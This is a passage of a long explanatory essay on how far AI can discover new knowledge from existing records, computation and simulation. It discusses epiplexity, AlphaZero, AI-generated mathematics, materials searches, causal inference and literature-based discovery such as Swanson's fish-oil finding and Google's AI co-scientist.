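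The third paradox is the idea that a model trained to predict data can at best copy the process that produced it. Finzi and colleagues quote Sutskever's example of a murder mystery. The writer may choose the murderer first and add clues afterwards, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to solve the crime. Finzi and colleagues created a version of this problem by running rule 30 for four steps and hiding some of the starting cells from the model. To predict the result well, the model had to work out what the hidden cells could have been, which the program that made the data never does. The computing it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

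The simplest way to estimate epiplexity is to train a network and measure the area between its loss curve and its final loss. A loss that keeps falling for a long time means the network is still learning structure from the data. This estimate is usually several times larger than a more rigorous one, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

The researchers compared kinds of data using models with up to 160 million parameters. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games, then small images. More than 99 per cent of the information in the images was noise, such as the exact shade of each pixel. This weakens LeCun's argument that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data as a language model, since most of what the eye receives may be just as unpredictable.

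Epiplexity measures how much structure there is, regardless of what it is about. A model trained on rule 54 may learn a great deal about rule 54 and a little that carries over to other problems, but it won't learn how well a compound that no one has made conducts lithium.

### Chess from the rules alone

AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2018, is the best-known example of a program that learned a lot without any observations. For chess, it started with the rules and a neural network with random parameters. Before each move it explored 800 possible continuations, and the network guided this search by estimating which moves were promising and which side was likely to win. After each game, training adjusted the network to favour the moves the search had ranked highest and to predict the result more accurately. The improved network made later searches better,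 which produced better games to learn from.

AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours on thousands of specialized chips. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

Finzi and colleagues argue that AlphaZero did learn something, because its network holds megabytes of structure that took a lot of computation to find and that nobody could see just by reading the rules of chess. By the classical measure of information, it learned nothing, because the rules already determine the best move in every position.

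This was possible because the rules of chess determine everything that matters in a game, including who has won, and a computer can apply them almost instantly. A computer can play real games of chess, but it can only simulate a battery, so the results depend on how accurate the simulation is.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics shares the first of these advantages, because theorems follow from axioms and definitions that are already known. Language models also draw on the centuries of human mathematics in their training data, but they can prove new results without anyone making a new observation.

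AI models have improved very quickly at solving mathematical problems. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version, according to QbitAI. Those problems already had known answers, however. To add to knowledge, a model has to solve problems that nobody has solved, and claims that models have done so have a mixed record.

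In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found published solutions that the keeper of the problem list didn't know about, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Stronger evidence that computation alone can produce new mathematics came in May 2026, when OpenAI published an unreleased model's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* later reported more results on long-standing problems. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. If so, the proofs might still be correct, but some of the credit belongs to those papers rather than to the model's own computation.

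The largest release came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and that the average published result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reported that nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt.

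A program can check some of this work. Lean is a language for writing out a theorem and every step of its proof, and a small, well-tested program checks that each step follows. If the proof passes, nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. Lean can't confirm that the formal theorem matches the English sentence in the manuscript, or that the result is new.

In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised another 14. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the mistakes, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI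 publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found them.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without them, 372 groups of results from 4,000 problems can't be turned into a reliable success rate. OpenAI chose what to publish, and several mathematicians suspect the model made up some of the questions itself.

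The more famous claims are in a similar state:

- **Navier–Stokes.** In September, OpenAI published a solution to a case of this problem about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.
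- **Kakeya and the Exponential Time Hypothesis.** OpenAI announced a proof of the first, a conjecture about the space needed to turn a needle, and a disproof of the second, a supposed limit on the speed of algorithms, on 26 October. It released the model's output so that experts could start working through it.
- **Yang–Mills.** On the same day, OpenAI claimed to have proved that the mathematical theory underlying much of particle physics exists. A committee of physicists released the Lean code and later the 1,147-page manuscript. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof establishes a weak kind of existence that the official prize rules specifically exclude. In a later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he describes the committee's assessments as mostly checks that the code matches the claims, and those of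 the other parts as highly incomplete.

A model has produced dozens of new theorems without new data, even if only the results with Lean proofs hold up and some of those turn out to be known already. Checking whether they matter now takes much longer than producing them. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), one mathematician said he found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as an editor, he would have put it straight in the bin.

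### Can simulation replace experiments?

Physicists have known the equations that govern ordinary matter since the 1920s, and they fit on a page. Some people conclude that most experiments are only a convenience, because a powerful enough computer could calculate the results. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a paper on AI in physics, uses the concept of epiplexity to make a more modest claim, that running a simulation turns structure implicit in the laws into a form that an observer with limited computing power can use.

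For very small systems, computation alone can be more accurate than the best available measurement. In 1968, Włodzimierz Kołos and Lutosław Wolniewicz calculated the energy needed to split a hydrogen molecule and got a value about one part in 10,000 above the limit set by the best measurement. Gerhard Herzberg, who had helped make that measurement, repeated it with better equipment and found that the calculation was right.

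Exact calculations get harder extremely fast as the number of electrons grows. Electrons influence one another, so an exact description of them, the wavefunction, needs a value for every combination of their positions. On a grid with ten points along each of three directions, one electron takes 1,000 numbers, the two in a hydrogen molecule take a million, and the ten in a water molecule take 10³⁰. Li₁₀GeP₂S₁₂, a solid that conducts lithium well, has 284 electrons in each unit of its formula, so describing just one unit would take 10⁸⁵² numbers, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

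Chemists have much better exact methods than filling in a grid, but the computation these methods require also grows steeply. Hong Gao and colleagues (2024) set a record with an exact calculation for propane, which has 26 electrons. They had to include 1.3 trillion arrangements of the electrons, and the answer was exact only under the simplifying assumption that the electrons could occupy just 23 orbitals.

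Most calculations on materials therefore use density functional theory, which works with the density of electrons at each point in space. The density depends on three coordinates no matter how many electrons there are, and when the size of the system doubles, the standard calculation takes only about eight times as long. The theory would give the exact energy if the formula for every part of it were known, but nobody knows the exact formula for one part, so researchers use approximations.

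Small errors in those approximations can ruin a prediction about a battery. Lithium moves through a solid by hopping from site to site, and each hop has to get over an energy barrier, E. The rate of hopping is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where kT is about 0.026 electronvolts at room temperature. If the calculated barrier is wrong by 0.1 electronvolts, which isn't unusual, the predicted rate is wrong by a factor of:

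e^(0.1/0.026) ≈ 50

That can be the difference between a useful material and a useless one.

Time is another problem. To follow moving atoms, a simulation has to advance in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second. Simulating a year of a battery's ageing this way would require about 3 × 10²² steps, which would take about a billion years on a computer that did a million steps a second. Engineers instead use simpler models of ageing, which they have to fit to measurements from real batteries.

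So the argument that experiments are only a convenience holds only for someone with far more computing power than anyone has. Finzi and colleagues likewise acknowledge that much simpler programs might predict natural data by simulating basic physics, but that this would probably take more computing than any physically possible observer could do. The laws of physics also don't determine which atoms start where, and no calculation can supply that information.

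### GNoME's crystals

The most ambitious attempt to discover materials by calculation is GNoME, which Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. They looked for stable crystals, which wouldn't break down into other compounds. A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of other known compounds, made from the same atoms, has a lower energy.

The team generated candidates partly by swapping elements in known crystals. A neural network trained on existing calculations estimated the energy of each candidate, and the team then checked the most promising ones with density functional theory. They added the results to the network's training data for the next round. By the end, more than 80 per cent of the candidates that the network selected by structure passed the check, up from less than 6 per cent at the start.

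GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with previously known compounds. About 381,000 of them were still stable when the team also compared the new structures with one another. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures. That tiny share is weak evidence of how many of the rest are real, because nobody had tried to make most of them.

The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the list in 2024 and judged that very little on it was at once new, believable and useful. Many entries differed from known compounds only in having one element swapped for a similar one, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements that no manufacturer would use. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to calling the entries materials before anyone had shown them to be useful.

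Part of the trouble comes from the calculation, which gives every atom a fixed place in a perfect crystal at absolute zero. In a real crystal, similar elements often mix at random over the same sites, so several ordered structures on the list may all be the same disordered compound that chemists already know. The results also depend on the approximation used. When the GNoME team recalculated the new compounds of two or three elements with a more accurate approximation, 16 per cent were no longer stable.

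A network trained this way can't correct such errors, because it is trained to reproduce the output of the approximate calculation. By the data processing inequality, it can't contain more information about real crystals than the measurements and approximations behind its training data. It is useful because it estimates in a fraction of a second what density functional theory takes hours to calculate, so the team could search far more candidates than they could have calculated directly.

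That is still useful to the battery company. DeepMind picked out 528 of the crystals as possible lithium conductors. The calculations may be too rough to identify the best one, and some of the crystals may be impossible to make, but a laboratory that could make and measure ten samples a day could try them all in 53 days.

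## What can existing records not tell us?

Looking up an answer is faster than testing 528 crystals for 53 days. Suppose the battery company had a perfect reader, a program that has read every paper, patent, database and laboratory notebook, forgets nothing, and draws every conclusion the evidence supports. The company might still need a laboratory for four reasons, some stronger than others. Records of what happened often can't show what caused it. Nobody has ever measured many of the quantities that matter. Published results are biased and noisy. Some systems magnify tiny errors until prediction fails.

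### Correlation and cause

Suppose the records cover 1,000 batches of one compound:

| | Conducted well | Conducted badly |
|---|---|---|
| Finely ground | 400 | 100 |
| Coarsely ground | 100 | 400 |

Fine grinding and good conduction go together in 80 per cent of the batches. Perhaps fine grinding gives a batch an 80 per cent chance of conducting well, and coarse grinding gives it a 20 per cent chance.

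But the table would look the same if grinding had no effect. Half the chemists might be careful people who grind finely and also keep out damp air, and the dry air gives their batches the 80 per cent chance of working. The careless half might grind coarsely and let damp air in, so only 20 per cent of their batches work. Nobody recorded the humidity, so the table can't show whether it or the grinding made the difference.

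The difference matters when the company orders everyone to grind finely. If grinding is the cause, 80 per cent of batches will conduct well. If dry air is the cause, only 50 per cent will, because the careless half are still making damp batches. With X for fine grinding and Y for good conduction:

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.8 in both worlds

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.8 in one world and 0.5 in the other

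The "do" means that somebody sets X on purpose instead of observing it. Records of another million batches would have the same proportions in both worlds, so they wouldn't help, but a small experiment would. If the company picked 20 batches at random from all its chemists, had them finely ground and found that 16 conducted well, that result would be 47 times as likely in the world where grinding is the cause as in the other.

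The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. In examples from *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), asking what a symptom indicates about a disease is seeing, and asking whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache is doing. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that cases like the two worlds above are the norm. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarizes their theorem as showing that, for almost all causal systems, observations do not determine the effects of interventions.

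*A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) notes, however, that the form of the randomness in data can sometimes reveal the direction of cause. Suppose Y is the roll of a die, X, plus 1 if a coin lands heads. The coin adds the same uncertainty to Y for every roll. Inferring X from Y is less uniform, because a Y of 1 or 7 fixes X, while any value in between leaves two options. The simpler explanation is therefore that X causes Y. This inference works only if the randomness is independent of the cause, which the data can't guarantee.

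In *The Causal Description Gap*, Emadi (2026) calculated how much observation can leave undetermined. One of his constructions can be pictured as a circuit with ten relays and ten lamps. A coin toss switches all the relays on if it lands heads and off if it lands tails, and each lamp lights only if the coin lands heads and every relay wired to that lamp is on. An observer only ever sees everything on or everything off, which fits all 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible wirings. But if someone holds one relay off, the lamps wired to it stay dark while the others still light half the time. Doing this to each of the ten relays in turn, over enough coin tosses, reveals the whole circuit.

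Emadi designed this circuit to be as hard as possible for an observer. He found that the gap nearly vanishes if the observer knows which variables can affect which, there are no hidden causes, and every combination of values sometimes occurs. Chemists often know a good deal about which variables matter, but hidden causes, such as the unrecorded humidity, are still a problem.

Even perfect experiments cannot answer some questions at the third level, imagining. If half the patients given a drug in a trial recover, and so do half of those not given it, the drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill and harm everyone who would have recovered. A trial that gives each patient only one treatment cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

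Hospital records have the same problem. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) analyses why researchers may not be able to use them to separate a patient's physiology from the care process, meaning what staff chose to test, treat and write down. For example, a blood test at three in the morning mostly indicates that someone was worried about the patient. Denis Agniel and colleagues reported in 2018 that for 118 of 174 laboratory tests, the timing of the doctor's order predicted survival better than the result did.

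The best-known medical example is hormone treatment after menopause. Studies that only observed women found much less heart disease among those who took hormones. The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women to hormones or a placebo, and in 2002 it reported 29 per cent more heart disease in the hormone group. Miguel Hernán and colleagues later reanalysed one of the older studies as if it had been a trial, and much of the disagreement disappeared. A perfect reader of the existing records might have done that reanalysis in the 1990s, but it would have had a harder time showing that the analysis was the right one before the trial reported.

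### Other people's experiments

Much of the scientific literature describes experiments, in which somebody intervened rather than only observed. The argument so far has left these out. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that the data from an experiment are still interventional when a model reads about it instead of carrying it out.

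They also tested whether a program could learn how to experiment purely by imitation. The program studied recordings of an expert working with five linked variables, A to E. The expert changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to raise a chosen variable as high as possible. D never influenced E in the training examples, even indirectly, but it was the main influence on E in the test. The program discovered this new link by changing the variables itself, then used it. Its choices were much closer to the best possible strategy than to strategies based on correlations.

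Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, did something similar. Lampinen and colleagues gave it four worked examples of using experiments to find out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. The examples covered only two of these features. Chinchilla could then handle the third, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

Reading can teach a model what past experiments found and how to design the next one, but it couldn't replace running it, even in these small artificial systems. When the researchers only let the program watch at test time, it could no longer do the task. They also expect models that practise experimenting to do better than those that only read about it.

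### Quantities that nobody has measured

Many gaps in the record exist because nobody has looked. Daniel Davies and colleagues estimated in 2016 that about ten billion combinations of four elements are chemically plausible, but databases of known inorganic crystals have a few hundred thousand entries. At ten samples a day, the battery company would need 2.7 million years to test the rest.

But existing records can sometimes predict a quantity nobody has measured, and do so more accurately than the first measurement. In 1871, Dmitri Mendeleev used the pattern of known elements in his periodic table to predict an undiscovered element below aluminium, with a density 5.9 times that of water. Four years later, Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran found it, named it gallium and measured a density of 4.7. Mendeleev told him that his sample must be impure. Lecoq de Boisbaudran purified it, measured again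 and got 5.9.

Extrapolating from existing measurements did not lead physicists to predict superconductivity. They had measured how the electrical resistance of a metal falls as it cools, but disagreed about what would happen near absolute zero. Some expected resistance to fall steadily to zero, some expected it to level off, and Lord Kelvin thought it would rise again. In 1911, Heike Kamerlingh Onnes cooled mercury to about 4.2 degrees above absolute zero, and its resistance suddenly vanished. This was superconductivity, which no theory explained until 1957.

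An AI that perfectly understood the existing records could fill a gap like Mendeleev's missing element, because chemists had already measured the elements around it. A lithium conductor that closely resembles known ones may well be a similar gap. Onnes, however, was measuring mercury at temperatures so low that a new effect, superconductivity, took over. The AI couldn't easily tell in advance whether a gap is like Mendeleev's or whether a new effect will appear.

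### A biased and noisy record

Even where people did measure something, the published result may be wrong or may be the lucky one of several attempts. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) could measure this for antidepressants because companies have to register their trials with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of 74 trials (51 per cent) positive, but 94 per cent of the trials published in journals looked positive. Companies hadn't published 22 of the negative or doubtful trials, and had written up 11 others so that they seemed positive. On average, the drugs looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the agency's files.

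Repeating published experiments gives a similar picture:

- **Psychology.** The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies in 2015. Of the originals, 97 per cent had reported a statistically significant result. Only 36 per cent of the repeats did.
- **Cancer biology.** Timothy Errington and colleagues set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. None of the papers had enough detail to do so without asking the original researchers. By 2021 the team had completed 50 experiments, and the typical positive effect was 85 per cent smaller than in the original.
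- **Lithium conductors.** In 2020, Saneyuki Ohno and colleagues sent identical samples to several laboratories. For the best conductor, the measured conductivities ranged from 1.3 to 5.8 millisiemens per centimetre, more than a factor of four, with no difference in the material at all.

A perfect reader would discount published results to allow for false positives. Suppose scientists test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true. Their experiments detect 80 per cent of the true ideas and wrongly support 5 per cent of the false ones, giving 80 correct positive results and 45 false ones. If journals publish only the positives, the reader can work out that each has a 64 per cent chance of being true, but can't tell which ones are true unless the papers contain other clues. Repeating each experiment and keeping only the ideas that test positive both times would leave 64 correct results and about two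 false ones.

The reader can recover some of the missing results if somebody kept them, as Turner's team did from the agency's files. Missing results are therefore the easiest of the four limits to reduce without a laboratory. But reading alone will not narrow Ohno's range to the right value. Somebody has to find out what the laboratories did differently and measure again.

### Errors that double

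Chaotic systems put a limit on prediction even when the laws are known and the records are excellent. In these systems, uncertainty grows exponentially. Take the weather, and suppose that an error in today's measurements doubles every two days. Measuring ten times more accurately buys:

2 × log₂ 10 ≈ 6.6 days

Measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by about 20 days. Each further week requires roughly ten times the accuracy, and perfect accuracy is impossible.

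In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use this to argue that some tasks have a low limit on performance for any intelligence. They put the useful range of weather simulations at about ten days, after which historical averages do better. That figure is already a little out of date. In 2024, Google DeepMind's GenCast, a model trained on decades of past weather, gave better probabilities than the leading European system up to 15 days ahead. It gained those extra days from existing archives, but it still needs fresh measurements every day to start its forecasts.

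Chaos is a weaker argument for experiments than it first appears. As Heninger and Johnson note, the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path isn't. Nobody can predict where one lithium ion will be in a millisecond, but a battery's current depends on the average of an enormous number of hops. (In some systems even the statistics drift unpredictably, and then this doesn't help.)

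A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the better you can control outcomes, the less you need accurate long-range forecasts. Someone balancing a broom on one hand can't predict where it will lean in ten seconds, but they only need to keep watching and correcting it. So chaos is mostly a reason to keep taking new measurements, which old records can't replace.

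### Could a better reader manage with far less?

The four limits don't determine how much people have missed in existing data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of superhuman AI for more than two decades, argues in *That Alien Message* (2008) that people have missed almost everything.

The essay is a story about a world where the average IQ is 140. One day the stars begin to flicker, one bit per second, and stop after 4,194,304 bits. Physicists and cryptographers spend ten years studying the pattern. They are left with two main theories, that it shows a five-dimensional space or that it encodes a cellular automaton. Then a second pattern arrives that fits only the five-dimensional theory, and the researchers start working out how objects in that space move. By the time the senders try to teach them the word for "rock", the people on Earth have worked out most of the senders'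 physics, although almost no time has passed for the senders.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data extremely inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple on a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its favourite theory.

He accepts that one bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. But even within that limit, 34 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one compound out of ten billion, if each answer rules out half of those left. The chemical literature contains billions of bits. On this view, the company's reader has enough data, and the unsolved problem is that people are bad at seeing what their data imply.

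The same reasoning weakens the example of the 1,000 batches. That table alone can't separate the effects of grinding from those of damp air, but a perfect reader has also read about damp in hundreds of similar compounds, the physics of how grains touch, and perhaps the weather reports for the days the chemists worked. Even when two explanations fit the table equally well, one will usually fit everything else ever written better than the other.

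The apple is a less convincing example, and the blogger titotal wrote a long reply to it in 2023. By a rough calculation, general relativity's corrections to Newton's gravity near the Earth's surface are around one part in a billion. Over a fall of one metre, that is about a nanometre, while one pixel of a webcam image might cover a millimetre, a million times more. The frames therefore contain essentially no evidence for preferring Einstein to Newton. Yudkowsky's claim holds only because it requires no more than that the theory be on the list. A long enough list would include every theory, and a reader would still need data to choose among them.

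Raye goes further in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, arguing that any finite body of evidence fits several incompatible theories, however intelligent the reader. His example is quantum mechanics, whose rival interpretations make identical predictions. Choosing the wrong one of these wouldn't harm the battery company, because it would build the same battery anyway. A wrong choice can harm the company when the theories fit every past measurement but predict different results for the next one.

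### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued the opposite in the same year. His essay *Thinkism* (2008) is named after the idea it attacks, that thinking cleverly enough is all it takes to solve a problem. He writes that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions just by reading and contemplating all the scientific literature, because the data for the right hypothesis don't exist yet. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's, he argues, would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Experiments on living things also take time, because nobody can speed up the metabolism of the cells they study. Kelly (2017) listed the belief that a superintelligence could solve most human problems among five assumptions for which he saw no evidence.

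*Limits to Learning*, an essay on the same side, asks whether you would rather have an IQ of 200 or get every research paper of the next fifty years today. Most people who want to cure a disease would take the papers. The choice is harder if the IQ is 400, as the essay then proposes, and nobody knows how high it would have to be to be worth more than the papers.

Much of this disagreement is about how many experiments AI would need. Kelly is sure that AI would speed up science, and expects it to ask questions that no human would. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can learn about a quantity from data that have exactly zero correlation with it. Even in his story, the people on Earth end up reading the senders' physics papers and sending orders to the senders' laboratories. If an AI that read data better than people do needed only a hundredth of the experiments they do now, Yudkowsky could fairly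 say that people waste most of their data, and Kelly that thinking hadn't been enough.

They do disagree on one factual question, whether biology's existing records contain enough to explain something like ageing. Kelly says the records don't. Yudkowsky's essay doesn't discuss ageing, but it implies that our failure to find the answer in the records is poor evidence that it isn't there. Protein folding, which Kelly mentions in the scenario he mocks, has since given each of them some support. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments could measure them, so the existing data had held far more than people had found in them. But those data included roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over half a century.

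Physics is also the subject most favourable to Yudkowsky's argument, because its basic laws are short and a little evidence can do much to identify them. A cell, by contrast, is the product of billions of years of accidents. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which makes 200 million pairs that might affect each other, and no known short formula predicts which do. A good reader could infer many of these effects from similar genes in yeast or mice, but it would be surprising if it could infer nearly all of them.

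Kelly's point about time holds up better than his point about thinking. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that machines could think at least 10,000 times faster than people. For a mind that fast, the twelve hours that a pellet spends in the furnace would feel like nearly fourteen years. It could plan the next experiment thoroughly while it waited, but the pellet would still need twelve hours. Engineers can shorten some waits, for example by heating batteries to age them faster. But heat can also start reactions that never happen at room temperature, and checking for them requires a battery that has aged at the normal speed.

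## What has been discovered by recombining published papers?

In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed a treatment for a disease without seeing a patient or running an experiment. He found it by comparing two groups of medical papers whose authors had apparently never read each other's work. This was an early practical test of how much people have missed in published research. Researchers now call the approach literature-based discovery, and many recent AI systems do something similar, much faster and with far more papers.

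### Fish oil for cold fingers

Swanson investigated Raynaud's syndrome, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes clamp shut in the cold. According to *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later search tool, he first found a few reports that people with Raynaud's had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. He then looked for papers on these blood problems that didn't mention Raynaud's, and learned that eating fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds that blood platelets tend to clump together in people with Raynaud's, and that fish oil reduces this too.

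The method joins two known links to suggest a third:

- A to B: people with Raynaud's tend to have thick blood.
- B to C: fish oil makes blood thinner.
- A to C: fish oil may help people with Raynaud's.

The conclusion is a guess until a trial tests it, even if both published links are right. Thick blood might be a harmless side effect of the disease, and then thinning it would do nothing for the fingers. The effect of fish oil might also be too small to matter.

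Soon afterwards, doctors ran a trial, reported in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to take capsules of fish oil or olive oil, then cooled their hands to provoke an attack. In the fish-oil group, the median time before an attack rose from 31 minutes to 46 after six weeks. Among patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, five of the 11 taking fish oil stopped having attacks in the test, compared with one of the nine taking olive oil. Fish oil didn't help patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease.

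So Swanson was at least partly right, although the trial was small and fish oil never became a standard treatment. The doctors may have had the idea without him, because they said they tried fish oil for its known effect on blood vessels.

Swanson found other links the same way. *Hypotheses generation as supervised link discovery with automated class labeling* lists one between magnesium and migraine, and another between a hormone involved in growth and arginine, an amino acid in food. Two placebo-controlled trials of magnesium for migraine, both published in 1996, had conflicting results. In one, attacks fell by 42 per cent with magnesium and 16 per cent with the placebo, while the other found no benefit.

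### Most pairs lead nowhere

With n topics, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so doubling the number of topics roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The US National Library of Medicine sorts medical papers under about 30,000 subject headings:

30,000 × 29,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 450 million pairs

Most of these combinations are worthless, and requiring a third topic that links the two doesn't rule out many of them. Inflammation connects thousands of diseases to thousands of foods, drugs and chemicals, so a program that only looks for shared topics can propose almost anything as a treatment for almost any disease.

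Suppose one pair in 100,000 points to a useful treatment, or 4,500 pairs in total. A very good filter might keep 90 per cent of the useful pairs and only 1 per cent of the others. It would then pass 4,050 useful pairs and about 4.5 million worthless ones, so fewer than one in a thousand of the pairs it kept would be useful. A laboratory testing ten a day would need more than 1,200 years to test them all.

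Attempts to repeat Swanson's discovery by computer show how hard it is to rank the suggestions. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* used only medical records from before 1986, so the program couldn't look up his answer. The program found 1,852 topics that might link Raynaud's to something else, but only 8 per cent were useful. Fish oil came 141st on its list of suggestions, and rose to 45th with the best combination of filters and ranking rule. That is impressive for a program, but a doctor working down the list would have had 44 other ideas to test first.

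Other ranking methods did much worse. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, fish oil came 1,025th for Raynaud's when the program counted shared topics, and 1,512th when it used a measure based on mutual information. Magnesium did better for migraine, at 166th and 458th. (These lists also included links that doctors already knew about, which pushed the new ones down.)

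Researchers knew which answer they wanted in all of these tests, so the results look better than they are. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* criticizes the field because almost every study tested its method on Swanson's earliest findings. A method that ranks fish oil highly may be tuned to that known answer and no better at finding new ones.

### Thermoelectric materials in old abstracts

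In 2019, Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used a better test, checking predictions against papers that appeared later. They searched for thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity, using only the abstracts of 3.3 million papers, mostly on materials science.

Their program, which had no built-in knowledge of chemistry, gave each word a list of 200 numbers and adjusted the lists so that words used in similar contexts got similar numbers. The researchers then ranked thousands of compounds by how close their numbers were to those of the word "thermoelectric". A compound could rank highly even if no abstract mentioned it with that word, because it might share other words with known thermoelectrics, such as terms for their crystal structure or electrical properties. This is Swanson's method, but it uses hundreds of weak links instead of one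 or two strong ones.

To check the ranking, the team trained the program 18 times, each time on abstracts from before a different year. Each time, they took the top 50 compounds that nobody had yet studied as thermoelectrics. On average, researchers were about eight times as likely to study these compounds within the next five years as ones picked at random. A compound of copper, gallium and tellurium appeared in the top five about four years before chemists reported that it was a good thermoelectric.

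However, the test mostly measured which materials chemists chose to study, not which ones worked. These can differ because chemists also read the literature and tend to try compounds similar to the last successful one. In 2023, Jamshid Sourati and James Evans showed that adding information about which scientists work on which topics made predictions of future discoveries up to five times as precise. This suggests that a program trained on old papers is partly learning where scientists will look next.

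The Berkeley team used density functional theory to calculate how well their top ten compounds should perform, and the average was higher than for known thermoelectrics. But these calculations have the same weaknesses as GNoME's, and chemists still had to make the compounds and measure them.

### An arthritis drug for Covid-19

The most useful result from reading papers so far may be a drug for Covid-19. BenevolentAI, a London company, had built a large database of relationships between drugs, genes and diseases, some of which it extracted from papers with software. In February 2020, Peter Richardson and colleagues used it to look for existing drugs that might keep the new coronavirus out of lung cells. They focused on AAK1, an enzyme that helps viruses enter cells. Of 378 compounds known to block it, 47 were approved as medicines and six blocked it strongly. Most of the six had serious side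 effects, so the team suggested baricitinib, a pill for rheumatoid arthritis.

Doctors then tested baricitinib in RECOVERY, a British trial with 8,156 hospital patients. Of those given the drug, 12 per cent died within 28 days, compared with 14 per cent of those who weren't. Baricitinib was already known to calm the immune system as well, and this is probably the main reason it works, so the suggestion may have been right for a partly wrong reason.

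Many other suggestions with a plausible mechanism failed. Hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, had slowed the virus in laboratory dishes, but in RECOVERY 27 per cent of the patients who got it died, compared with 25 per cent of those who didn't. Nobody reading about the two drugs in February 2020 could have reliably predicted that baricitinib would help and hydroxychloroquine wouldn't, because the trials that showed the difference hadn't been run yet.

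### Google's AI co-scientist

Swanson's research needed a person to read the papers, and later programs could only match words, but language models can read the papers. In February 2025, Juraj Gottweis and colleagues at Google introduced the AI co-scientist, a system in which several copies of Gemini 2.0 do different jobs. Some search the web and write hypotheses, some criticize the hypotheses, and others compare them in pairs to give each a chess-style rating. The system then revises the best ones. Google published three tests of it in biology.

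Google asked an AI system for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Specialists chose five of the suggestions, and three of those drugs slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish. Of three further drugs with less published support, one worked. Four of the eight therefore failed an easy test, since many drugs kill cancer cells in a dish without helping patients. One of the successes was binimetinib, a melanoma drug. Doctors had already tried it on some leukaemia patients with little benefit, in a trial that Abhishek Maiti and colleagues published in 2019.

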